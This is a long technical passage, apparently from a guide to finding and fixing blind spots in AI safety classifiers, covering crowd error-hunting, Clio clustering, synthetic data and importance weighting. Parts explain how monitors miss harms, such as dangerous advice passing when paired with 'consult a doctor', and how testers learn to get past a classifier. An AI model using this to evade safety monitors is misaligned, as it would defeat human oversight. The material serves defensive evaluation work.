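For the "disagree" group, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, while a simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group. If it contained a fifth of the comments, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

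Uncertainty sampling worked better here than random or diversity-based selection. The task was to decide whether a comment belonged to a known group, so the uncertain cases were at the group's edge. A safety team could use the same approach after finding a few confident misses of one kind, by asking reviewers which other outputs show the same mistake. The approach requires those first examples, and the people labeling them must be able to say what the mistake is.

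None of these searches can find a failure that is missing from the pool. *GH-ESD* (2025), which groups the errors of image models, notes that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are rare in the test data. With a generative model, a team can address this by writing new inputs and examining the outputs. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for text-to-image models, systematically varying the prompts to isolate the smallest detail that causes a failure.

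## Asking people and language models to find failures

The algorithms described so far search outputs that are already in the pool, and they need features that separate the errors from everything else. A person who knows the subject can start from a guess instead. Someone might suspect that the classifier's training data contains no insults aimed at a small religious group, write a few, and check whether the classifier scores them as safe. They couldn't get this idea from the classifier's score, because the score reflects only what the classifier learned from its training labels.

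### Paying people for confident errors

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked people to find the errors of two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier misses 5% of it, reviewers have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and they will also see about 1,000 false alarms. The researchers instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages that a classifier got wrong. Trusted judges then decided whether each page really was an error.

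The first version paid one cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. Workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges' decisions, so they couldn't tell whether they were searching well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's label immediately and gave them provisional points, which were converted to cash when a judge confirmed the error. But workers now submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful, because those were much easier to find than hateful pages it had labeled harmless. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

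The final design had two groups of tasks. One asked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed, and the other only for harmless pages that it flagged, so the system could reject the wrong type of page immediately. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to the full 50 cents near 100%. A page that the classifier got right with only about 60% confidence also earned a small bonus.

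For comparison, student interns checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's scores, a method that finds more errors than a plain random draw. In the hate-speech test, they found errors on 9% of the pages, while 27% of the workers' submissions were errors. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. At that rate, about one in 15 hate-speech submissions was such a page. Most of the errors in the random sample were close to the classifier's decision boundary.

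These rates are based on the pages workers submitted, not all the pages they looked at. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so they could drop pages it got right, and the study doesn't report how much searching this took. Because workers were looking for failures, the cases they found show that failures exist, but the 27% doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in normal use.

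The errors the workers found formed patterns. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of these errors, it did fairly well on the rest, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the errors the workers found. The two methods evidently find different errors, so a team that pays people to search should also keep reviewing a random sample.

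The researchers published a longer version in a journal in 2015. The NYU Center for Data Science argues in an account of that version that people are much better than a learning system at judging where a dataset might have gaps. The 2011 paper mentions real examples of hatred towards dwarves and towards data miners, which few developers would think to look for.

### What the payment rewards

A bonus that rises with the model's confidence doesn't guarantee that workers look for the most confident errors. Suppose the bonus is proportional to confidence, so an error at 99% pays about 50 cents and one at 75% pays 37.5 cents. A worker who needs ten minutes to find an error at 99% and five minutes to find one at 75% earns about $3 an hour from the more confident errors and $4.50 from the less confident ones. A steeper scale would reverse this. Suppose the bonus were instead proportional to ln(1/(1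 − confidence)), the reward that Maurer and Bennette used in their search, and an error at 99% still paid 50 cents. An error at 75% would then pay 15 cents, and the worker would earn about $1.80 an hour from the less confident errors.

The original rule also pays the full amount for near-copies of earlier cases, the same flaw Bansal and Weld found in the bandit's reward. Paying less for cases that resemble earlier ones would help. So would a bonus for serious harms, because the rule pays the same for serious and mild ones.

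A safety team would also have to change the task, because its classifier scores an AI system's outputs rather than existing web pages. If testers write the outputs themselves, they may produce texts the system would never generate. It is better to have them write prompts, let the system answer, and pay them when the answer is unsafe and the classifier passes it. Immediate feedback also teaches testers how to get past the classifier, so the team may prefer trusted staff or contractors over an open marketplace.

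Testers' pay also depends on the judges. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once they had seen the page. This assumption is doubtful for safety policies, because the clinicians in OpenAI's project often disagreed. Paying testers only when two judges independently agree would prevent many disputes, but testers would then avoid the ambiguous parts of the policy.

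### Contradicting the classifier's rules

In Beat the Machine, workers get no hint about where to look. Vandenhof and Law give them one by summarising the classifier's confident behaviour as short rules, such as "a review that contains *best* and does not contain *bad* is positive". A standard algorithm extracts the rules, and each text matches at most one of them. The worker sees a rule along with a matching text that the classifier confidently gave the critical label, and does one of three things:

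- If the classifier's label is wrong, the worker reports the text as an error.
- If the label is right, the worker edits the text until the correct label changes while the rule still applies.
- If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the task.

For example, a worker could turn "the best film of the year" into "the best thing about this film is that it ends". The edited text counts as an unknown unknown only if the classifier still labels it positive with high confidence. Each discovery is worth 1 minus the cost of the worker's action.

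Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. They created blind spots by removing one cluster of texts from each training set. The gain in utility over the bandit search was smallest on the food reviews. Part of the gain probably comes from workers' freedom to invent cases, because the bandit could only pick existing texts. Workers' edits and errors already in the test data both contributed substantially. A team should count the two separately, since only the errors in existing texts are known to occur in its pool.

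The rules made a large difference on two of the datasets, compared with the same task without rules. They helped little on the film reviews, where they described the classifier poorly (60.7% precision). A team can measure how well the rules predict the classifier's behaviour before paying anyone, because this takes no human labels. Vandenhof and Law used a simple model that adds up evidence from individual words. Word rules may describe a classifier built on a language model poorly, so this check matters more for current safety classifiers.

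A useful rule for a safety classifier might be "a response that contains *consult a doctor* and does not contain *overdose* is safe". A worker would edit a harmless response to recommend a dangerous dose but keep *consult a doctor*. If the edited response still passed, the team would have good evidence that the classifier relies too heavily on that phrase.

### Comparing people's descriptions with the classifier's features

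Inventing cases is harder with images than with text. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), asked instead where people and the classifier disagree about which existing images are alike. They used photographs of six kinds of object but trained the first classifier on only three of them: birds, zebras and trains. It therefore mislabelled every aeroplane, giraffe and clock. Their method repeats these steps:

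1. People describe about 1,000 new images in words.
2. For each image that the classifier labels with at least 0.65 confidence, the method lists the 100 most similar images according to the classifier's features and the 100 most similar according to people's descriptions.
3. It compares the two lists, giving more weight to images near the top.
4. The 100 images with the least overlap go into the training data with their correct labels, and the classifier trains again.

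If the classifier labels an aeroplane as a bird, its list may be full of birds, while the list based on descriptions will be full of aeroplanes.

Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round. A version that added only images of the three missing objects reached 83% by the fifth round, but it requires knowing which objects are missing. Over that version's nine rounds, errors on the missing objects fell from 51% of all predictions to 9%, while errors on the three original objects rose from 2.8% to 5.6%.

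The classifier's confidence changed before most of the errors disappeared. At first, its wrong answers about the missing objects had a mean confidence of 0.785, against 0.678 for its other errors. In the faster version, this gap had closed by the second round, when 410 of 987 predictions were still errors about the missing objects. Fairly few labels had turned many unknown unknowns into known unknowns. In a safety review loop, uncertainty sampling could then find the rest, so a search may need to supply only the first few dozen examples from a blind spot.

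Han and colleagues report that their method found more unknown unknowns than the bandit and the coverage search for the same number of selected images, but the comparison does not count the work of writing the descriptions. The study used an existing collection with five captions per image, or about 5,000 captions for every 100 images selected. It also took the training labels from those captions, by choosing the object people mentioned most. People had in effect labelled all 1,000 images before the method selected any, and comparing those labels with the classifier's answers would have revealed most of the errors directly.

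The method makes more sense if a language model writes the descriptions. It could summarise in one sentence what each output does, and the team would review the outputs whose neighbours by summary differ most from their neighbours by the classifier's features. This would work only if the summaries mention whatever makes an output unsafe.

Han and colleagues also describe a 2020 extension of Beat the Machine that needs fewer descriptions. People find patterns in the errors, and a second classifier trained on those patterns looks for more errors of the same kind. The method could suit a team that already has several examples from one blind spot.

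### Describing a blind spot and writing more cases

People can describe a blind spot as well as collect examples of it. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) ask them to state what an image classifier should have learned and what it has actually learned. In the cats and dogs example, it should have learned to use noses and whiskers but has learned to use colour. A description like this also covers white dogs that nobody has photographed yet.

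In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared how well people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write such descriptions. They began with texts that a smaller classifier got wrong with at least 0.65 confidence. They generated more of these errors with programs that swap words or alter characters while keeping the meaning. In one film review, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" caused a confident error.

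The person or GPT-3.5 first explained the error in general terms, then suggested a different cause that might produce errors nobody had seen, and wrote new labelled texts to fit each explanation. The researchers added these texts to the training data, increasing it by 2%, then retrained the classifier and counted its confident errors on altered test texts. As a baseline, they instead added the same number of known errors with corrected labels.

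The table adds up the confident errors of two classifiers under two kinds of alteration.

| Task | Confident errors before | After adding corrected errors | After adding GPT-3.5's texts | After adding people's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2,482 | 2,354 (−5%) | 2,046 (−18%) | 1,504 (−39%) |
| Is a film review positive? | 5,266 | 4,876 (−7%) | 3,982 (−24%) | 4,290 (−19%) |
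| Does a passage answer a question? | 6,351 | 5,488 (−14%) | 4,913 (−23%) | 6,134 (−3%) |

Lippmann and colleagues report an average reduction of 22.37% with GPT-3.5 and 15.78% with people. These averages give most weight to the question-answering task, which had the most errors and which several participants misunderstood. If all twelve combinations of task, classifier and alteration count equally, the gap nearly disappears, with averages of 23% and 22%. People did much better at comparing sentences, but in one question-answering test their texts increased the number of confident errors by 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts never changed by more than about one percentage point.

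The difference in cost is much clearer, with the 168 participants costing $1,072 and GPT-3.5 costing $46. But people sometimes noticed things GPT-3.5 missed, for example that changing "June 15" to "John 15" creates a reference to the Bible. For safety review, a reasonable division of work would be for subject experts to describe the blind spot and a language model to write the variations.

The study is weaker evidence about natural blind spots because it counted errors on test texts that programs had altered, so it mainly shows better resistance to such alterations. The main comparison also lacks a version with the same number of ordinary synthetic texts, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed. A team can check an explanation directly. If a tester thinks the classifier passes dangerous advice when it comes with a disclaimer, the team can write ten dangerous responses and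 compare their scores with and without the disclaimer.

A follow-up suggests that a team doesn't need to choose its starting errors very carefully. Chen (2024), in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, expected the best results from errors with a high data value, an estimate of how much an example contributes to a model's performance. Errors picked at random worked better. The best version cut confident errors by up to 32.7%, though it also gave training examples different weights.

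A language model may share the classifier's blind spots. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes (see the section on selection rules), and the risk is greater if the language model helped label the classifier's training data. If the language model rates a kind of bad advice as good, it won't propose that advice as a failure, and it may label its own examples wrongly. The team should have people check the labels on a sample of the generated cases, and collect suggestions from people before showing them the model's list.

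### Finding patterns in real conversations with Clio

Explanations written by people or language models start from an error or a suspicion. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a tool for cases where nobody has either. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it groups real conversations so that analysts can see patterns they did not search for:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic or the task that the user set.
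2. The system turns one attribute into embeddings and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, and analysts browse it on a map that they can colour by size, growth or safety score.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

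To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers may have missed concerning conversations in clusters with high ratings and few flags, and raised false alarms in clusters with low ratings and many flags.

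| Group of conversations | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit content | Often failed to flag them |
| Unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes | Flagged only 31% |
| An uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged only 60% |
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged them wrongly |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Flagged several clusters wrongly |
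| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Often flagged them wrongly |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Flagged too many |

Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers flagged CVs because they contain so much personal information, as attempts to track people typically do. Most of the misses involved a familiar harm in a less familiar form. Claude may have refused in a missed conversation, so reviewers still have to read the responses to find out whether it gave a harmful answer.

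Clio also revealed abuse that no classifier of single conversations could detect. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

There is less evidence that Clio finds unanticipated risks. Anthropic used Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. In both cases Claude first selected the relevant conversations, so the company had already decided where to look. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy already prohibited.

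Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers when they looked for the classifiers' mistakes. If Claude and the classifiers both miss the same harmful material, its cluster has a low rating and few flags, so it looks harmless. Small groups can also go unnoticed in larger clusters. Suppose a rating model gives a 5 to each unsafe output it recognises in the invented pool's blind spot and a 1 to everything else.

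| Where the blind spot's 600 outputs are (invented figures) | Average rating if the model recognises all 300 unsafe outputs | Average rating if it recognises 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Within one cluster of 3,200 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Within one cluster of 32,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with average ratings below 1.75 out of their plot to keep it readable. A similar chart would show the blind spot only if it had its own cluster and the model recognised at least 113 of its 300 unsafe outputs. A safety team should also look at the highest individual ratings in each cluster, and it can cluster the outputs by more than one attribute. For example, clustering by the kind of advice in the response might separate good advice from bad where clustering by the user's topic would not.

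Privacy protection makes small groups even harder to see. Clio normally drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how Clio's summaries can leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A random sample of 50,000 outputs from the invented pool would contain about 30 from the blind spot, so at that cutoff Clio would drop them even if it grouped them perfectly. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety work and lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results.

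A successor, *Urania* (2025), replaces Clio's informal privacy protections with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. This limit also weakens any pattern that comes from only a few people, including a new attack in its first days. A team can find widespread problems from privacy-protected summaries alone, but someone needs authorised access to individual outputs to look for rare ones. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a harmful pattern is absent.

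## Correcting the training data

Searches and random reviews give a team examples of its classifier's confident misses, but the classifier improves only when engineers retrain it on better data. The correction that takes the least work is to weight each existing label in training, without collecting new data.

### Weighting the labels a team already has

Engineers normally train a classifier to minimise its average loss over the labelled outputs. If the selection rule picked mostly uncertain outputs, that average represents those outputs rather than the whole pool. Multiplying each output's loss by its selection weight makes the average representative of the pool.

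Weights matter most when a classifier is too simple to label everything correctly, because avoiding one error then means making another. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example of four groups on a line, a single boundary can classify either B or all of C correctly, but not both. B and C each hold 5% of the data. Suppose reviewers have labelled two items from B and 40 from C, 20 of them safe.

| Position of the boundary | Labelled items it gets wrong | Share of all data it gets wrong |
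|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 20 | 2.5% |
| Middle of C | 2 | 5% |

Unweighted training puts the boundary in the middle of C, which is the worse of the two positions. Each label from B represents 2.5% of the data, and each label from C only 0.125%. When labels are weighted by these shares, the better boundary has an error of 2.5% and the worse one 5%, so training produces the better one. A flexible classifier could get B and both halves of C right, which would remove the trade-off.

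Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues fit this pattern. They fitted a straight line to curved data, using a selection rule that favoured unusual points. The unweighted line followed those points, while the weighted line nearly matched the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. They also trained a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its parameters, on an unbalanced set of handwritten digit images with some wrong labels. Weighting slightly worsened both loss and accuracy on the test data. In three further settings, including balanced digits and pictures of clothing, weighting made little difference or did slight harm.

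Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Selection picks hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. Suppose a network's true average loss is 0.30, overfitting lowers the training figure by 0.10, and selection raises it by 0.08. The unweighted figure is then 0.28, close to the true loss. Weighting removes only the selection bias, so the weighted figure is 0.20. In the line-fitting test there was almost no overfitting to cancel, so removing the selection bias helped and had no downside.

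Farquhar and colleagues offer five rules of thumb:

- Weights help more when the selection rule is good at picking outputs with a high loss.
- They help more when the team expects little overfitting.
- They have a larger effect on very unbalanced data.
- They matter less if the training data already differs from the data the model will meet in use, because that difference outweighs the selection bias.
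- For measuring a finished model they cost little and usually help.

These rules conflict when applied to safety review. The data is extremely unbalanced, which favours using weights, but safety classifiers are large networks that can overfit, and new attacks make the traffic differ from any labelled set.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, dispute the account of cancelling biases. They tested depth uncertainty networks, which average over several depths and so overfit less on small datasets. If cancellation were the full explanation, weights should have helped these networks, but they had almost no effect on test loss across nine datasets with 40 runs on each. They suggest that weights do reduce bias but add an equal amount of random variation. The paper contradicts itself about which of the two biases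 was larger in these networks, which weakens its evidence. Under both accounts, weights should do little for a neural classifier.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can stop working altogether. When they trained deep networks with different weights, the weights changed the networks' behaviour early in training, but the effect shrank with each further pass over the data if the network could fit every label.

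A short calculation shows why. Let z be the logit in favour of the correct label. When z is large, the usual training loss is close to e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 300 therefore has the same effect as lowering the logit by ln 300, or 5.7. The network can offset this by raising the logit a little further. As training continues and all the logits grow, 5.7 becomes a shrinking fraction of them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the effect.

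Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the weights' lack of effect to this exponential shape rather than to the size of the network. If the loss instead falls like 1/z, an example with a weight of 300 has a loss of 300/z. It therefore needs a logit 300 times as large to reach the same loss as an unweighted example, and longer training doesn't erase that difference. Losses of this general kind restored the effect of the weights and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Few teams will want to change their loss function for this, but it is an option when weights seem to have no effect.

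Stopping training early is a simpler way to preserve the effect of the weights. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights shift a network's decision boundary early in training, but networks with different weights end up with similar boundaries if training goes on long enough. Engineers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data (OpenAI used at most three for its 2022 classifier), so some of the effect may remain. Byrd and Lipton found that two common training techniques, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, also restore part of the effect, but they object that nobody knows how strong the regularisation should be to produce the intended weighting.

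Even a gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, point out that actively chosen data can improve a network's results because its skew limits overfitting, not because it covers the field well. They also report that nobody has systematically explored reweighting in materials science. A safety team should treat weighting the training data as an experiment with an uncertain result, but it should always use weights when measuring error rates.

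### One label that counts as much as 300 others

In practice, weighting can give a few labels a large influence on training. In the invented pool, with 500 random reviews and 4,500 from the uncertain band, each label has a weight of 2,000 if it comes from either confident band and 6.6 if it comes from the uncertain band. One unsafe output that the model confidently rated safe then counts as much in training as 301 uncertain outputs and carries about a tenth of the total weight on unsafe examples. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the safe outputs as unsafe, about five of those mistakes would come from the confident safe band, and together they would carry a third of that total.

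A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted labels would give as stable an average:

effective number of labels = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 5,000 labels here have an effective sample size of 515. The team collected 4,500 of them from the uncertain band, but reweighting gives those labels only 3% of the total weight, so the training data is hardly more informative about the average loss than the randomly sampled labels alone.

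Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. The next table shows the result for two ceilings.

| Weights (invented figures) | Weight of a label from the confident bands | Unsafe share of the weighted training data | Uncertain labels that equal one confident miss | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27% | 1 | 5,000 |
| Clipped at 20 | 20 | 23% | 3 | 4,010 |
| Clipped at 100 | 100 | 12% | 15 | 1,220 |
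| Full | 2,000 | 2% | 301 | 515 |

Clipping the weights makes training more stable but brings back part of the skew. A ceiling of 20 preserves most of the labels' value but leaves the unsafe share of the training data more than ten times too high. It also reduces the weight of the labels that reveal confident misses. No ceiling is right in general, so a team should train a few versions with different ceilings and compare them on random outputs held out of training.

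Selecting confident outputs for review with higher probability avoids much of this problem. If the team reviews 1,500 outputs from the confident safe band instead of 480, each output's weight falls from 2,000 to 640 before any clipping.

Weights can't correct an error in a group with no labels. In the four-group example, if reviewers have labelled nothing from B, B adds nothing to the weighted loss. In the invented pool, a random share of 500 has only a 14% chance of including an unsafe output from the blind spot. If the share includes one of the blind spot's 300 safe outputs and no unsafe one, a weight of 2,000 on that label would push the scores of the whole blind spot down further.

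Putting a large weight on some other confident miss makes the classifier fit that one example more closely, but it doesn't fill the gap either. The 1,920 confident misses are of many kinds, and training on an example of one kind corrects the classifier's errors on the others only if the classifier treats them as similar.

### Collecting different labels

If the missing labels are the problem, the team has to change which outputs reviewers see. The easiest way is to always reserve a share of reviews for randomly selected outputs. At 500 random reviews a week, the team would collect 10,000 labels in 20 weeks, including an average of 19 confident misses, three of them from the blind spot. Engineers can add most of these labels to the training data, but they should permanently set some aside for testing.

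Nineteen examples in 20 weeks is slow, and drawing from every cluster of similar outputs can be faster. Dasgupta and Hsu's answer to their own example is a method called hierarchical sampling:

1. Software arranges the pool in a tree of clusters. The root contains every output, and each cluster splits into smaller ones.
2. Reviewers label random outputs, at first from the root. Each label counts for every cluster that contains the output.
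3. When the labels show that a cluster's parts are purer than the whole, the method replaces the cluster with its parts.
4. The next draws favour clusters that are large and may still contain many minority labels.
5. When the budget runs out, every output gets the majority label of its cluster, and engineers can train any classifier on the result.

In the four-group example, once the labels show that group D is almost pure, the method nearly stops drawing from it and uses the saved reviews elsewhere. If A and B are still in one cluster, B makes up a tenth of it, so 30 random labels from that cluster include about three from B.

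Dasgupta and Hsu prove that the method works well when the data can be divided into a fairly small number of nearly pure clusters. With their settings, the final error is at most about three times that of the best set of clusters, plus a margin that the team chooses. The number of labels needed grows with the number of clusters divided by the margin. This guarantee is useful for common errors, but the blind spot's 300 unsafe outputs are only 0.03% of the invented pool, so the margin would have to be smaller than 0.0003 to cover them. With 300 clusters, dividing by that margin gives more than a million, which is the size of the whole pool.

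The method can also do worse than random selection. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size. In the first, 5% of the labels are in the minority, and a further split would remove that error. In the second, the labels are evenly divided and no split helps, yet the method draws ten times as many labels from it. The method would likewise direct too many reviews to a part of the safety policy that reviewers can't apply consistently.

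Step 5 is risky for safety data. If the blind spot is in a large, mostly harmless cluster, its unsafe outputs all enter the training data labeled "safe". A safety team can use the first four steps to choose which outputs to review, then train only on the human labels.

### D-CALM

Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, combine clusters with uncertainty sampling. Their method divides the pool into ten clusters and uses a separate set of labelled texts to estimate the classifier's error rate in each. Every cluster then gets a share of the next reviews in proportion to its error rate:

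reviews for a cluster = batch size × its error rate / (sum of all the error rates)

If the batch size is 50 and the error rate is 20% in one cluster and 5% in each of the other nine, the first cluster gets about 15 reviews and the others get about four each. The method splits each cluster into as many subclusters as it has reviews, picks the most uncertain text from each subcluster, and retrains the classifier. It repeats these steps with the new error rates until the budget runs out.

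Hassan and Alikhani tested the method on eight text datasets, including two on hate speech, with budgets of 100 to 300 labels. They compared it with other rules at five budget sizes per dataset, using the average across classes of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Classifier | Better than random selection | Better than uncertainty sampling | Better than uncertainty sampling in fixed clusters |
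|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a neural language model | 33 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Support vector machine, an older method | 26 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

With BERT, D-CALM beat random selection by more than five points in 15 of the 40 comparisons. Plain uncertainty sampling sometimes left the classifier with an extremely low score, which rarely happened with D-CALM. On a dataset that sorts hate speech by its target, D-CALM also spread its labels and errors more evenly across the targeted groups. However, the five budgets on each dataset come from the same runs, so the 40 comparisons are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments would be.

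The method also needs more labels than its budget suggests. It used between 500 and about 2,400 labelled texts per dataset to estimate error rates, and then chose only 100 to 300 labels. A safety team would have to draw the texts for estimating error rates at random, and 2,000 random outputs from the invented pool would include about one from the blind spot. The estimated error rate for the blind spot's cluster would therefore not reveal the problem.

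Inside each subcluster, D-CALM picks the most uncertain text, so it reaches a confident miss only if everything else in the subcluster scores just as confidently. Drawing at random within subclusters would suit safety work better. It would also help to replace the error rate with the rate of misses when misses are the worse error, as Hassan and Alikhani suggest.

### Balancing by metadata

Clusters come from an embedding, which may not separate the groups that matter. Metadata such as each output's language, product or customer type offers another way to divide the pool. OpenAI's square-root rule, described earlier, is a moderate form of such balancing.

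Markov and colleagues report that only about 5% of their training texts were not in English, and that they had not rigorously evaluated the classifier on other languages. If 5% of a pool is not in English, square-root weights raise the share of non-English texts in the sample to about 19%. Reviewers would then see almost four times as many of these texts, and would be more likely to notice a blind spot in one language.

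Balancing the training data works only for groups that somebody records. Bad advice worded like good advice can come from any product, in any language, and no field in the records will identify it.

### Adding examples from a known blind spot

Once a search has found a blind spot, the team can add examples of it to the training data. OpenAI's model, for example, confidently flagged harmless text containing identity terms such as "black women". To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote sentence templates that tended to trigger the error, such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled in a demographic group to create examples of hate and an object, such as "black blanket", to create safe examples.

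The repair works because of the contrast. A classifier that reacts only to "black" or only to "selfish" gets the blanket example wrong, so it has to use both the identity and the insult to fit all the examples.

The researchers tested on production traffic and measured the result with AUPRC, a form of average precision that equals 1 when every undesired text scores higher than every safe one. The table shows the averages for five categories as the researchers added data in two stages.

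| Category | 90,000 public texts | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled production texts added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples substantially improved hate detection. The production texts then improved it much further, which suggests that synthetic data is useful as a stopgap but is a poor replacement for labels from real traffic. The score for graphic violence fell by almost half after the first stage. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but synthetic examples made up 43% of the training data at that point, enough to affect categories they weren't meant for.

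An AUPRC for the whole category doesn't show how many false alarms on identity terms disappeared. Markov and colleagues say that balanced templates did not fully eliminate the bias, and that the classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay".

In another test, performance got worse when the team added twice as many synthetic examples as there were labelled texts and took each example's label from its prompt instead of from a person. Adding synthetic examples that people had labelled and inspected clearly improved performance in rare categories. A team with a large and careful set of labels should therefore have people check any synthetic examples it adds.

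### Overcorrection

Correcting the training data can make a classifier that missed unsafe outputs start flagging harmless ones. Suppose the unsafe outputs in the hypothetical blind spot all contain a phrase such as "consult a doctor", and so do 20,000 outputs in the confident safe band, nearly all of them harmless. If engineers add several hundred unsafe examples with this phrase and no safe ones, the classifier can learn to treat the phrase itself as a sign of danger. It would then catch the 300 unsafe outputs it had missed, but it would also raise almost 20,000 false alarms.

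OpenAI's classifier probably learned to flag "all immigrants." in a similar way. Markov and colleagues warn that templates carry the same risk, because a classifier can learn to flag every sentence that fits the template.

To prevent this, the team should add safe examples that match the unsafe ones in topic, wording and length. The blind spot already contains 300 such safe outputs, and reviewers who search it will label some of them anyway. It also helps to start with a few new examples and add more only while test results improve.

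To test a repair, the team needs fresh cases from the blind spot, both unsafe and safe. A classifier that had memorised a template would pass if the same template produced the training and test cases, so the team should hold out whole templates, whole clusters or one tester's work for testing. If the new classifier catches all 50 fresh unsafe cases, the true miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 6%, by the 3/n rule.

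Testing the new classifier only on the blind spot can't show whether it got worse elsewhere, so the team also needs a random sample. Running a classifier takes no human labels, so the team can make this test more sensitive by scoring the whole pool with both the old and new classifiers, counting the outputs whose verdict changed, and reviewing 100 of them drawn at random.

| Repair (invented figures) | Outputs newly flagged | Unsafe among 100 of them |
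|---|---|---|
| Well targeted | about 300 | nearly all |
| Overcorrected | about 20,000 | one or two |

Outputs that changed from "unsafe" to "safe" need the same check, because the new examples may have weakened the classifier on other harms.

Markov and colleagues also used a test that shows what a classifier's score depends on. It deletes pieces of a flagged text one at a time while the score stays above 0.8. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were truly unsafe, and a manual review of the others found shortcuts such as relying on full stops. After a repair, the same test would show whether "consult a doctor" has become a trigger. Because the test works only on flagged texts, it can reveal false alarms but not misses.

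### Whether active selection is worth the trouble

Selecting outputs at random would make most of these corrections unnecessary, but it would find too few harmful examples to train a classifier of rare harms. OpenAI's mixed selection found between 10 and 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling did. The case is different when a team fine-tunes the AI system itself on people's preferences.

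*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. In the online version, the pairs come from the model being trained. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain how to respond. From these it took the pairs of responses that differed most in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The comparison method picked pairs at random.

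The researchers trained four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Reward models and language models supplied the preference labels, not people. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge model preferred a model's responses after this training to its responses before it.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, even when OpenAI's GPT-5 models were the judges. A cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as one with random pairs. The researchers think that responses from the current model are already informative, so training on a random pair improves the model nearly as much as training on a chosen one.

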